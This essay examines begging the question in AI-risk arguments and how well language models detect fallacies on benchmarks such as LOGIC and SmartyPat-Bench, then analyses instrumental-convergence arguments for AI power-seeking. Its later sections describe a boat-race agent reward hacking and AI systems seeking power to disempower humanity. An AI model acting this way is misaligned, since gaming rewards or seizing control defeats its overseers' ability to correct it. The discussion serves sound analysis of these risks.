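# Can language models detect question-begging in persuasive arguments about AI risk?

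## What begging the question is and how three other faults hide it

An argument begs the question when it supports its conclusion with an assumption that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. Aristotle described this fault of reasoning in the fourth century BC, and logicians still use its Latin name, *petitio principii*. In everyday English, "that begs the question" often means "that raises the question". Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* traces this usage to a literal misreading of the old phrase.

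Begging the question matters a good deal in disputes about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause catastrophic harm. Writers on both sides write long essays about events that have not happened yet, so a reader often has little to go on except the arguments. The reader can ask a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to check an essay for hidden assumptions. To judge the model's answer, the reader needs to know what counts as begging the question, and philosophers disagree about this more than the short definition suggests.

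### Arguments, validity and circles

Ebert's *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge* defines an argument as a set of claims in which the arguer offers all but one as rational support for the remaining one. The supporting claims are the premises, and the claim they support is the conclusion. An argument is valid when true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "All whales are fish, and all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is valid even though whales have no gills, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion.

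A circular argument passes this test. Its simplest form is "P, therefore P", where the conclusion must be true if the premise is, because they are the same claim. Fallacy Files points out that such an argument is even sound whenever P is true. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion follows will therefore find nothing wrong.

A serious essay that argues "P, therefore P" words the premise and the conclusion differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* repeats an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which unlimited free speech must benefit the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone should be perfectly free to express opinions. Aristotle noted in *Topics* that a repeated claim is harder to catch when it is restated in synonyms. He listed four other ways to beg the question: assuming a general claim that covers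 the disputed case, assuming particular cases of a disputed general claim, assuming one of two statements that imply each other, and asking for the conclusion piecemeal. Someone using the piecemeal method to show that medicine is the science of health and disease would ask the listener to grant the claim about health first and the claim about disease afterwards. This method suits a long essay because the two halves can be ten pages apart.

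Other circular arguments have several steps. A writer supports A with B and B with C, but the only support for C is A. Descartes gave the familiar example of believing in God on the authority of the Bible and believing the Bible because it is the word of God. Each added step makes the circularity harder to see, and writers often leave out the premise that completes the circle.

Some arguments are not circular but still give a doubter no reason to accept the conclusion. Suppose two people disagree about whether execution is murder or a justified killing, and one of them argues that capital punishment is murder and therefore wrong. The premise differs from the conclusion, but only someone who already condemns capital punishment would grant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a subtler case from the philosopher John Biro: every member of a certain committee went to Eton, Fortesque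 is on the committee, so Fortesque went to Eton. If the only way to establish the first premise is to check every member, including Fortesque, then nobody can know the premise before knowing the conclusion. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians to the committee, the same argument is a good one, because someone can know the premise without first checking where Fortesque went to school.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last group is a separate kind. Wilson argued that every real case of begging the question has a premise equivalent to the conclusion. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) replies that a premise can depend on the conclusion for its acceptability without being equivalent to it. The Fortesque case favours the reply. "Every member went to Eton" is a much broader claim than "Fortesque went to Eton", and whether the argument begs the question depends on the bylaw, which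 is not part of the argument.

### Why every valid argument can look circular

An old puzzle suggests that every valid argument begs the question, which would make the charge empty. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot go beyond what the premises already commit one to, so anyone who asserts the premises has in some sense assumed the conclusion. John Stuart Mill put the worry in this form in the nineteenth century, and Fulmer (2024), in *Is Validity Circular?*, finds related versions as far back as the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, accused of arguing in a circle, joked that he seemed to stand charged with "affirming the antecedent", which is a valid form of inference.

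Fulmer shows how hard it is to define a vicious sense of "contain" that fits only circular arguments, as distinct from the harmless sense that fits all valid ones. He takes four arguments that everyone would call circular, including "God exists and inspired the Bible, so God exists", and tests definitions of circularity that refer only to the sentences, their meanings and their truth. A definition that requires a premise to repeat the conclusion word for word misses this example because its premise is longer, and one that requires a premise to mean the same as the conclusion misses it because the premise says more. A definition loose enough to cover all four arguments requires roughly that the conclusion be true in every possible situation in which the premises are true, which is the standard definition of validity. Three of the candidate definitions cover all four arguments, and Fulmer proves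 that each is equivalent to validity.

Fulmer leaves this puzzle open. He notes that it concerns arguments as abstract sets of sentences, while the fallacy may lie in the act of inferring, which involves particular people and their evidence. Most proposed answers place the fallacy in that act.

### What the philosophers answer

In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle explains begging the question by the order in which people come to know things. He says that we know some things through themselves and others through something else, and that a person begs the question by trying to prove through itself something that is not self-evident. His example is a construction of parallel lines that relies on facts nobody could demonstrate unless the parallels existed. On this account, an ordinary valid argument does not beg the question, because its premises can be supported by something other than its conclusion.

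Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that the charge of begging the question was outdated. Caravello, in *Breaking out of the Circle*, quotes him as allowing only two proper complaints against an argument: that the conclusion does not follow, or that one does not accept the premises. Since begging the question is neither, Robinson concluded that the ban on it was a rule from a debating game that people no longer play. Roy Sorensen replied with an argument whose single premise is that such a fallacy exists and whose conclusion repeats that premise word for word. Robinson cannot object that this begs the question without admitting that the fault exists, but Caravello observes that he can deny the premise. Caravello then offers a more elaborate argument that Robinson's rule leads to contradiction. It depends on a premise about itself, much like the sentence "this sentence is false", and may not persuade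 readers who distrust such constructions. A simpler reason to keep the charge is that "I do not accept your premise" covers both a premise that needs better evidence and a premise whose only evidence is the conclusion, and an author who wants to repair an essay has to know which problem the premise has.

In the 1980s, Frank Jackson explained begging the question in terms of the purposes of arguing. *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects* (Davies, 2008) sets out his distinction between convincing people and "teasing out", which means showing them what follows from things they already accept. An argument that works well for teasing out can be useless for convincing someone if, given their background beliefs, the evidence for its premises doesn't support them. Vilaró, in *Una definición pragmática de la falacia de petición de principio*, denies that arguing has any purpose beyond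 rational convincing. This disagreement hardly matters for a persuasive essay, which is meant to convince.

Walton (1991) treats begging the question as a fault in dialogue. Whoever makes a claim has a burden of proof, a duty to support it when the other party asks. In his analysis, begging the question is a tactic for escaping that duty, because the circular structure blocks critical questions that the other party has a right to ask. The account applies to essays too, because a reviewer can ask the blocked questions on behalf of a reader, who cannot interrupt. The word "tactic" is less helpful because it suggests intent, which a reviewer usually cannot see, and an author can beg the question sincerely.

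Sinnott-Armstrong (1999), in *Begging the question*, distinguishes an argument from its uses. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, reports the resulting test, under which an argument begs the question if one's belief in a premise depends on one's belief in the conclusion, or on one's reason for believing the conclusion. In Ritola's example, someone assumes from Jones's manner that he is a bachelor, infers that he has never married, forgets how that belief arose, and later offers "Jones has never married" as proof that he is a bachelor. This person's argument is circular, but someone who read in the municipal register that Jones never married could offer the same proof without begging the question.

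Ritola does not think this settles the matter. He imagines two thinkers who do not believe in God and try to prove God's existence from what they clearly and distinctly perceive. They then realise that, in their situation, they could trust their perception and memory only if God existed. Their proof is circular, even though neither has based any belief on the conclusion. Ritola concludes that we need both an account of how people form their beliefs and an account of which claims can support which. The second is more usable for reviewing an essay, because a reviewer cannot look into the author's history of belief but can check whether the text gives a doubter any support that does not depend on the conclusion.

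Sorensen also argued, in *'P, therefore, P' without Circularity* (1991), that even an argument whose conclusion repeats its premise need not beg the question. One of his examples is "There is at least one argument typed in black ink ..." When printed in black, the argument is evidence for its own conclusion. One can object that the reader gets this evidence from seeing the ink, not from the premise. But that objection relies on what the reader can see, so it still grants Sorensen's point that an argument's form alone doesn't settle whether it begs the question.

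### Who is to be persuaded, and of what

The accounts that have replaced Robinson's rule require a reviewer to look outside the text, at the evidence, the audience or the purpose. Sanford (1972), in *Begging the Question*, observed that people usually understand the charge in relation to the beliefs of the person, or the sort of person, whom the argument addresses. Suppose an essay opens with "Since advanced AI systems will be hard to control, governments should license them." Readers who already worry about control and disagree only about policy will accept the opening clause. But an essay begs the question if it offers the same clause to readers who doubt that AI is dangerous, as a reason to think it dangerous. So a person who asks for a review should tell the reviewer whom the argument is meant to persuade, and of what. Otherwise, two competent reviewers can guess differently and reach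 opposite verdicts on the same text.

Fischer and Pendergraft (2013), in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, try to limit this dependence. They distinguish begging the question against a particular audience from begging it in general, and propose that an argument begs the question in general when its proponent has no reason independent of the conclusion for accepting a premise. They avoid asking who would accept the premise, because that would make a point of logic depend on the psychology of particular people. Their test works less well for essays, because an author may have excellent evidence but never mention it, and unmentioned evidence doesn't help a reader who doubts the premise.

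Even with the audience fixed, experts can disagree about whether an argument begs the question. The Consequence Argument holds that if the distant past and the laws of nature together determine our acts, then our acts are not up to us. The philosophers Christopher Hill and Hilary Bok wrote that it begs the question, and others read David Lewis as saying the same. Fischer and Pendergraft defended it against that charge. The disagreement ran for decades, even though all of them are specialists and the argument fits in a short paragraph. If a test marks a language model right or wrong against one expert's label on a text like this, it will partly measure whether the model happens to agree with that expert.

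Making the charge of begging the question too freely is also a risk. Johnson (1967), in *Begging the Question*, called the charge one of the most effective ways to win an argument, because a skilful questioner drives an opponent back to bare principles that the opponent cannot support further. Every argument rests on some premises that it doesn't argue for, so the lack of an argument for a premise doesn't prove that it begs the question.

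### Question-begging, controversial and false premises

Aristotle wrote that an arguer whose premise is as uncertain as the conclusion has demonstrated nothing, but that this alone does not beg the question. The premise and conclusion must also be more closely connected, as when they amount to the same claim.

Suppose someone argues that machines will never outthink people because no computer has beaten a world chess champion. The premise is false, and anyone can look up the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Now suppose someone else argues that people will lose control of AI because AI systems will do all the work of human scientists by 2030. That premise is controversial, but a reader who expects people to stay in control can still weigh it against the record of progress. If the premise were instead that developers are building something they will be unable to govern,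 the argument would beg the question, because the premise restates the conclusion and gives a reader who doubts it no reason to accept it.

A useful test for question-begging is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could check the premise without first settling the conclusion. A premise that fails this test may well be true, and an author who believes it with good reason is especially likely to miss the fault. A false premise needs correction, a controversial one needs more evidence, and a question-begging one needs a new line of support that starts from something the doubter can accept.

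### Three faults that hide it

A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs but does not state. Consider these lines:

1. Future AI systems will be far better than people at achieving whatever they pursue.
2. People cannot stop a system that is far better than they are at achieving what it pursues.
3. So future AI systems will take control of the world away from people.

A reader can accept the first two lines and still doubt the third, because the systems might pursue only the modest tasks people set them. The argument also needs the claim that they will pursue something that involves taking control. That claim is most of the conclusion, and nothing in the three lines supports it. Some writers argue for it on independent grounds. An essay that includes such an argument doesn't beg the question at this point, though it may still be mistaken.

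Equivocation is the use of a word in one sense in one step and in another sense in a later step, so that the argument only seems to connect. An essay that seeks to reassure might run:

1. An AI system is a tool.
2. A tool does only what its user directs it to do.
3. So an AI system will do only what its user directs it to do.

In the first line, "tool" seems to mean something people build to use, and hardly anyone will object to that. In the second, it means something that does nothing of its own accord. If the word has the second meaning in both lines, the first line restates the conclusion. If it has the first meaning in both, the second line claims that nothing people build for use ever acts outside their direction, and readers worried about AI doubt that this is true of AI. The argument begs the question on either reading, and the shift in meaning hides this.

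An unresponsive reply leaves an objection standing, because it answers a different point or restates the disputed claim. For instance:

1. An advanced AI will resist being switched off, because it will want to survive.
2. Critics object that a machine need not want to survive.
3. But a machine that wants to survive will treat every off switch as a threat, so the critics are wrong.

The last line assumes the desire that the critics questioned. A writer trying to reassure readers about AI can do the same thing by answering the worry that good training may fail in new situations with the claim that a well-trained system behaves well everywhere. This can do more harm than silence, because the reader believes the writer has dealt with the objection.

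The faults also occur together. Fallacy Files discusses a textbook argument that infers that abortion is wrong from the premise that "murder is morally wrong". The argument is invalid without the missing premise that all abortions are murders. A reader can see only after adding this premise that the word "murder" already assumes abortion is wrong. A reviewer therefore has to reconstruct the argument before judging it, but a careless reconstruction can attribute to the author a premise that the author never needed.

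None of the three faults always amounts to begging the question. Most everyday arguments leave out premises that no one would dispute. The argument "Death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness" uses "end" in two senses, which makes it invalid but not question-begging. Proving that Calgary is not Canada's biggest city misses the point if the claim was that it is the fastest-growing, but the proof assumes nothing about growth. A reviewer who finds one of these faults must still check whether the argument there depends on its own conclusion.

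### What it means to have a model review a text

A person who wants a language model's assessment gives it the position text, meaning the statement, argument or essay under review, and an instruction. The instruction may be as open as "find the weakest step" or as narrow as "does the fourth paragraph assume what it sets out to prove?" This difference matters because detection means finding a fault without being told where or what it is, whereas recognition means judging correctly whether a fault that someone else has alleged is real and serious. In the argument about tools, a model detects the fault if it is given only the three lines and a general request for criticism, and it points out that "tool" has changed its meaning. It recognises the fault if it is given a critic's complaint about the word and correctly agrees. A model that agrees with every complaint would also pass this test, so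 a fair test of recognition has to include complaints that are wrong. Asking which fallacy a short passage contains, as many fallacy datasets do, is between detection and recognition, because the model is told that there is a fault but not which one. An author checking a draft before anyone else has read it needs detection, while an editor assessing a hostile critic's letter mostly needs recognition.

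## Asking a model to name the fallacy

The simplest way to have a language model review an argument is to paste the argument in and ask which fallacy it commits. Researchers have built several datasets to test how well this works. Some of these datasets treat circular reasoning and equivocation as separate types, so they offer direct evidence on begging the question, although most of that evidence comes from texts of one or two sentences.

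### How researchers build and score the tests

To build a fallacy dataset, researchers collect texts and list fallacy types, and annotators record which types each text contains. Researchers may then ask a model whether a text contains a fallacy, which type it is, or which sentences contain it (the "span"). *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) and similar tests instead measure whether fallacious arguments sway a model.

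For classification by type, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the annotators' type. Yes-or-no detection needs more care, because a model can find every fault by objecting to everything. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the model reports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

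Suppose half the texts in a test are sound and a model calls all of them fallacious. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67 even though it hasn't distinguished sound texts from fallacious ones. When the task is to mark spans of text, partial overlap earns partial credit. For example, if annotators mark two sentences as circular and a model marks those two and the next two, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5.

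### Quiz examples

*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani et al., 2022) introduced LOGIC, a set of 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quiz websites. One of its circular arguments is "We know God exists because he made everything." The language models of the time did poorly on LOGIC, and a classifier that compared the structure of arguments beat the best of them by about five F1 points.

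LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so on its own it can test only how well a model classifies fallacies. To test yes-or-no detection, *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) adds valid statements from SNLI, an unrelated collection of sentence pairs. A model could do well on this mixture by telling the two collections apart, without judging any reasoning.

The fallacy types also don't match the faults that matter here. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reproduces the LOGIC item "Did your misleading claims result in you getting promoted?" The question presupposes that the claims were misleading, which is close to begging the question, but it is labeled "intentional", a type that also includes moving the goalposts.

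*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on LOGIC. Given only the names of the fallacy types, the models picked the right one 56% to 63% of the time. The researchers then had one model explain why each training example was fallacious and another turn the explanations into a few typical patterns for each type. Adding these patterns to the instructions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 62.7% to 73.2%. The best result, 74.2%, came from OpenAI's o4-mini when it was also given a similar example of each type.

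Stronger models released since then probably score higher, but some of the remaining errors are disagreements about labels. In one item, a doctor defends a treatment because it has long been standard practice in the department. LOGIC labels this "irrelevant authority", while o4-mini's first choice was an appeal to popularity, which Papadopulos and colleagues consider a reasonable answer. To get a perfect score on LOGIC, a model would have to label cases like this the way the annotators did.

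### Corrected pairs and marked passages

*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing sound arguments by pairing each faulty inference with a corrected version. GPT-4 drafted faulty inferences for 232 types of fallacy. Human experts revised them, then corrected each one with as few changes as possible. The dataset, FALLACIES, has ten faulty and ten correct inferences for every type. A model cannot tell the faulty inferences from the correct ones by topic or style, so this is a better test of detection than one that takes its sound arguments from a different source.

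GPT-4 correctly judged whether an inference was right 87.7% of the time, but it named the type of fallacy in only 35.0% of the faulty inferences. So a model that gives the wrong label may still have noticed the fault, and its explanation may be more useful than the label. Telling the models the name and definition of the relevant fallacy beforehand made almost no difference to GPT-4 and made several weaker models worse at detecting faults.

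Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can mark the sentences that contain a fallacy and name its type. Their dataset, *MAFALDA*, has 200 annotated texts from online discussions, quizzes, climate news and political debates, and it accepts more than one label where several seemed defensible. GPT-3.5, the best model they tested, had an F1 score of 0.627 for deciding whether there was a fallacy, and 0.138 for marking the right sentences with the right type. Four people who tried 20 of the texts averaged 0.749 and 0.186. Because people also scored low at marking sentences, a model's distance from the reference labels is weak evidence of whether its criticism is good.

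Agreement between annotators depends heavily on their task. Helwe and colleagues describe an earlier set of Reddit comments for which agreement was 0.515, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For FALLACIES it was 0.856, but those annotators only had to check whether an inference was correct and, if not, whether it fitted the fallacy it was written to illustrate. That is much easier than finding and naming a fault in someone else's prose.

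### Reddit jokes and false alarms

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, wanted examples less obvious than quiz questions, so they used a Reddit forum where people post deliberately bad science questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" They chose 502 of the 2,500 most popular posts, and two of the researchers labelled each one with one or more of 14 types of fallacy. They presented this collection, SmartyPat-Bench, at the AAAI conference in 2026. For comparison, they added 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages.

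DeepSeek V3 had the highest F1 score for yes-or-no detection, at 0.934, and the weakest of the nine models scored about 0.85. Xu and colleagues report that the models missed almost no fallacies, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. If a model missed none of the 502 faulty texts, its F1 score equals 1,004 / (1,004 + false alarms). On that assumption, DeepSeek V3 raised about 71 false alarms, on 14% of the sound sentences, and a model with a score of 0.85 raised about 177, on 35% of them.

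Xu and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to over-analysis by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Claude 3.7, for example, objected that the advice that beginners should start with a flat board was too general. Two comparisons between related models support this explanation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3, scored about 0.85 against V3's 0.934, and Claude 3.7 scored 0.863 with extended thinking and 0.873 without it. But the second difference is small, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and LLaMA 3.1 also scored about 0.85 even though they are not reasoning models, while the reasoning model o3-mini came third.

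The instructions may also explain some of the false alarms. Xu and colleagues told the models that they would receive "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether each sentence had one. A person who asks "which fallacy does this essay commit?" makes the same mistake. It is better to ask whether the essay commits any, and to say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

The reasoning models did better at naming fallacy types. Xu and colleagues asked each model for a ranked list of labels. They gave 1 point for a correct label in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and deducted the same amounts for wrong labels. o3-mini came first with a total of −8, and LLaMA 3.1 came last with −305. DeepSeek R1 beat V3, and extended thinking improved Claude 3.7's total.

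No model had a positive total, so "better" here is relative. The scoring also favours short lists. A model that puts the right label first and adds three wrong ones scores 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4, or about −0.08. The annotators gave 621 labels, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking gave 1,836, and o3-mini gave 1,139, the fewest of any model. Some of o3-mini's lead may come from giving fewer labels. We also can't infer from results on one-line jokes how extended thinking affects the judgement of longer criticism, which the LMCA dataset of expert-rated critiques is designed to measure.

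### Results for circular reasoning and equivocation

Overall scores mix these two faults with many others, such as personal attacks and false causes. The separate results are thinner:

| Test | Circular reasoning or begging the question | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIC (Papadopulos and colleagues) | The best-recognised type for every model | GPT-4.1 mini recognised none |
| FALLACIES (Hong and colleagues) | No separate figure | No separate figure; for the wider group of ambiguity fallacies, GPT-4 detected 83.0% correctly and named 40.0% |
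| SmartyPat-Bench, Reddit posts (Xu and colleagues) | 43% to 86%, on 7 posts | 51% to 89%, on 189 posts |
| SmartyPat-Bench, generated sentences (Xu and colleagues) | 75% to 100%, on 20 sentences | Not tested |

The SmartyPat-Bench figures count an answer as correct if the right label appears anywhere in the model's list, which favors models that give long lists. Seven posts are also too few to rank models, since each is worth 14 percentage points. One of the examples of begging the question is "If people hate spoilers, then why did Snape kill Dumbledore?" This is a joke that gives away the plot of a Harry Potter book. It has no conclusion for a premise to assume, so withholding the label would be reasonable.

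The generated sentences give a clearer result. Xu and colleagues wrote a formal rule for each of 11 types of fallacy, then had a model supply facts that fitted the rule and turn them into sentences. Their rule for begging the question requires that the support for a claim rely on the claim itself, as in Descartes's example of the Bible. Most models recognised nearly all of the sentences that followed this rule. Together with the results on LOGIC, this is fair evidence that models can recognise circular reasoning when a short text states all of it.

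Most of the equivocation examples are puns, so the category is easier than it looks. "If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon?" depends on two senses of "cures" that no reader would confuse. In an essay where "tool" slowly changes its meaning, by contrast, both senses are plausible in context, and the sentences that use them may be pages apart.

### When the label misleads

Helwe and colleagues illustrate circular reasoning with the claim that the iPhone is the best smartphone because Apple creates the best products. They treat the premise as depending on the conclusion, but the sentence doesn't establish that, because someone might think highly of Apple's products after reading reviews of its laptops and headphones.

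It is easy to make this mistake with an argument about AI:

1. Societies adapt to any technology that takes decades to spread.
2. Advanced AI will take decades to spread.
3. So societies will adapt to advanced AI.

Suppose a model calls this circular because the first line assumes that AI is like earlier technologies. The argument is valid, and a reader who worries about AI will probably dispute both premises. But that reader can check the first premise against the history of electricity and the car, and the second against figures on how quickly businesses are adopting AI. Neither check requires first deciding whether societies will adapt to AI, so the argument is not circular. The author should look for better evidence or narrow the first premise, but an author who trusts the label may abandon the argument instead.

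The label would be correct if the author applied the first line to AI only because they were convinced that people will cope with it. As with Fortesque and the committee of old Etonians, the wording alone doesn't show whether the label is correct.

Pessimistic arguments can attract the same wrong label. For example, someone might argue that people lose control of whatever they do not understand, that they do not understand advanced AI, and that they will therefore lose control of it. A doubter can test the first premise against medicines that doctors prescribed safely for years before anyone knew how they worked. In both cases, a reader can check the label by asking the model which premise depends on the conclusion and what evidence for that premise a doubter could find elsewhere.

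The definitions in these datasets can cause the opposite error. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. A model that applied this definition strictly would approve "P, therefore P", even though they list circular reasoning as a fallacy.

### From short examples to long essays

In a one-sentence example, the model only has to see how the premise and conclusion are related, but in a twenty-page essay it must first work out which claims support which. Researchers have mostly avoided texts of that length because they take so long to annotate. Helwe and colleagues needed an average of 12 minutes to annotate each of their texts, and left out a set of news articles longer than 5,000 characters. *Flee the Flaw* (2024), which describes the structure of 400 arguments from LOGIC, also leaves longer and more natural arguments to future work.

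Hong and colleagues warn that a model's chance of checking a whole argument correctly may fall exponentially with the number of steps. If a model judges each step correctly 87.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only about 27% of the time. This estimate is rough because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and it assumes that someone has already divided the essay into steps.

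Textbook wording helps the models too. Quiz writers phrase a fallacy so that students will recognise it, whereas the author of a persuasive essay has usually removed anything that looks like one. Hong and colleagues also made sure that each faulty inference had exactly one fault. In an essay, a hidden premise may allow a word to change its meaning, and a reviewer who stops after naming one of these faults will miss the other.

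The sound arguments used as controls are a further weakness. Most of the web sentences in SmartyPat-Bench are not attempts to persuade anyone, so they cannot be used to measure how often a model would wrongly find a fallacy in a good but controversial argument. Labels of "no fallacy" can also be wrong. Helwe and colleagues re-read 71 texts that earlier annotators had labelled sound and found fallacies in some of them. The earlier annotators had missed these because they checked each text for only one type of fallacy.

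An argument also gets the same label regardless of its audience. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) describes circular reasoning in LOGIC as a text that returns to its beginning without having proved itself. Xu and colleagues define begging the question as using one statement as both premise and conclusion. Neither definition mentions whether the reader doubts the conclusion.

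### Naming a fault as a first screen

Asking for a label can still be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and gives an author a specific suspected flaw to check. Papadopulos and colleagues had o4-mini list the five patterns that best matched each LOGIC item. Its first choice belonged to the right type 66.7% of the time, but the list included the right type 88.5% of the time. An author therefore does better to check the argument for each listed pattern than to accept the first choice. The very low miss rate on SmartyPat-Bench also supports using labels as a first screen, which should miss little but can raise some false alarms.

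How many false alarms an author can tolerate depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose an essay has 100 sentences, three of them fallacious, and a model checks each sentence separately with the error rates estimated above for SmartyPat-Bench. The model would catch all three and wrongly flag between 14 and 34 of the others. An author might accept that many false alarms before publication, but if an editor forwarded the whole list to a contributor, most of the objections would be wrong.

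Checking an essay one sentence at a time would also miss a circular argument whose parts are far apart, because no single sentence contains it. Asking a model to name the fallacy therefore works best on a short argument that someone has already extracted from the essay, with its premises and conclusion written out.

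## Finding the premises a long argument leaves out

Before anyone can judge that short argument, someone has to extract it from the essay and fill in the premises that the author never wrote down. The job has five steps, whether a person or a model does it:

1. Fix the exact conclusion, including which cases it covers and how likely or extreme the author takes the outcome to be.
2. List the premises that the author states, with the place of each in the text.
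3. Find each inference that does not go through, by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
4. Write the weakest premise that would repair the inference.
5. Ask whether someone who doubts the conclusion would grant that premise, or could find evidence for it without accepting the conclusion first.

The third step requires a specific situation because saying only "this doesn't follow" doesn't show what is missing. The missing premise has to rule that situation out. For example, the earlier argument about AI systems taking control needed a premise that ruled out systems that pursue only modest tasks.

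### The weakest repair and the most charitable one

Let P stand for the stated premises and C for the conclusion. Adding the premise "if P, then C" always makes the argument valid. It is also the weakest premise that does so, because any other premise that works implies it. But it doesn't help a reviewer, because anyone who accepts P and doubts C already doubts this premise too. A reviewer who stopped here would conclude that every incomplete argument begs the question.

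The fourth step should produce a premise that is no stronger than the argument needs but still gives a reason for the conclusion. Suppose a driver says, "The bridge is closed, so we will be late." The weakest premise that completes the argument is "if the bridge is closed, we will be late", but a passenger who expects to arrive on time won't accept it. A slightly stronger premise, that the next bridge adds half an hour and they have ten minutes to spare, gives the passenger something to check on a map. "A closed bridge makes every traveller late" would be too strong, because it is easy to refute and the driver's argument doesn't need it.

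The most charitable way to fill a gap in an argument is to add the most plausible premise the author might have had in mind. This keeps a reviewer from attacking an argument nobody made, but the reviewer may end up making the author's argument for them. A model trained on many essays about AI risk can supply a better argument than the one on the page and then judge the essay sound. It may also weaken the conclusion from "AI will take control" to "AI might cause trouble", because a weaker claim is easier to support.

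An author can use both repairs. The weakest one shows what the text currently depends on, and the most charitable one suggests how to revise it. The reviewer should label each one so that the author doesn't mistake a suggested argument for one already in the essay.

### From "power is useful" to "AI will seek power"

A familiar argument for worrying about AI runs:

1. Power is useful for almost any goal.
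2. So the AI systems we build will seek power.

Writers on AI risk call the idea behind the first line instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the inference in his influential statement of the idea, writing that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

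The conclusion must be stated precisely first, because "seek power" can mean very little. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that he hopes to receive his salary every month, that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and that very few people want to rule the world. An essay about catastrophe needs the extreme sense, so the conclusion used here is that some of the AI systems people deploy will try to take enough power to leave humanity permanently without control.

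The argument has one stated premise, and there are two ways it can be true while this conclusion is false. First, an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He adds that the common phrase "will be incentivised" blurs this distinction, since it can mean either that having something would be valuable or that pursuing it would be rational. Second, the premise is about "almost any" goal, and the systems we build may have goals that are exceptions. For example, if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

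Both gaps can be filled by adding the premise that training will give some of these systems goals that make taking control from people worthwhile, and that those systems will plan well enough to recognise this. The much stronger premise that every goal makes taking control worthwhile would also fill them, but the milk example refutes it, and the weaker premise is enough.

Someone who expects developers to train obedient systems will not grant the repaired premise, and the usefulness of power gives them little reason to. Power was just as useful to Thorstad, and he still decided against robbing the bank. An essay that relies only on the usefulness of power therefore begs the question at this step, but it can avoid this by arguing separately about what training produces.

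*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues separately for the step from problematic objectives to power-seeking. The third of its six premises is that systems which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which do but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a conditional claim that if a capable system plans strategically and has problematic objectives, it can be expected, "in general and by default", to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. He calls this claim empirical and describes a possible exception, an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns, but never considers plans that would gain it more control. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly separates the claim that some systems will develop misaligned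 goals from the claim that misaligned systems will seek power.

Carlsmith gives two kinds of evidence that training could produce problematic objectives. First, developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. One AI system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, even a perfect measure of success can produce the wrong objective, because a system may learn to pursue something that only correlated with success during training. Human evolution selected for passing on genes, but people use birth control. Someone who doubts that AI will take over can accept both examples, so Carlsmith does not beg the question here, although his evidence may still be too weak.

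Thorstad thinks the premise that AI systems will be misaligned is too weak. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would not disempower anyone, so the argument also needs a premise about how badly goals will go wrong. He notes that many of the known examples of misalignment involve very simple systems. To show that language models are different, he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

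The same procedure applies to Thorstad's example. He infers from the model's answer that more capable systems are unlikely to pursue such an aim at all costs. This inference needs the premise that a system that gives the right answer when asked will also act on it. A reader who worries about AI doubts exactly this premise, and Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding what people want from pursuing it for its own sake. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence, though, against the narrower fear that a system will misunderstand a badly worded instruction.

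Another way to repair the original argument is to assume that, without careful planning, an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Gallow mentions the objection that training a system for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than others, but he grants the random draw for the sake of argument. He finds that a perfectly rational agent with random desires would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

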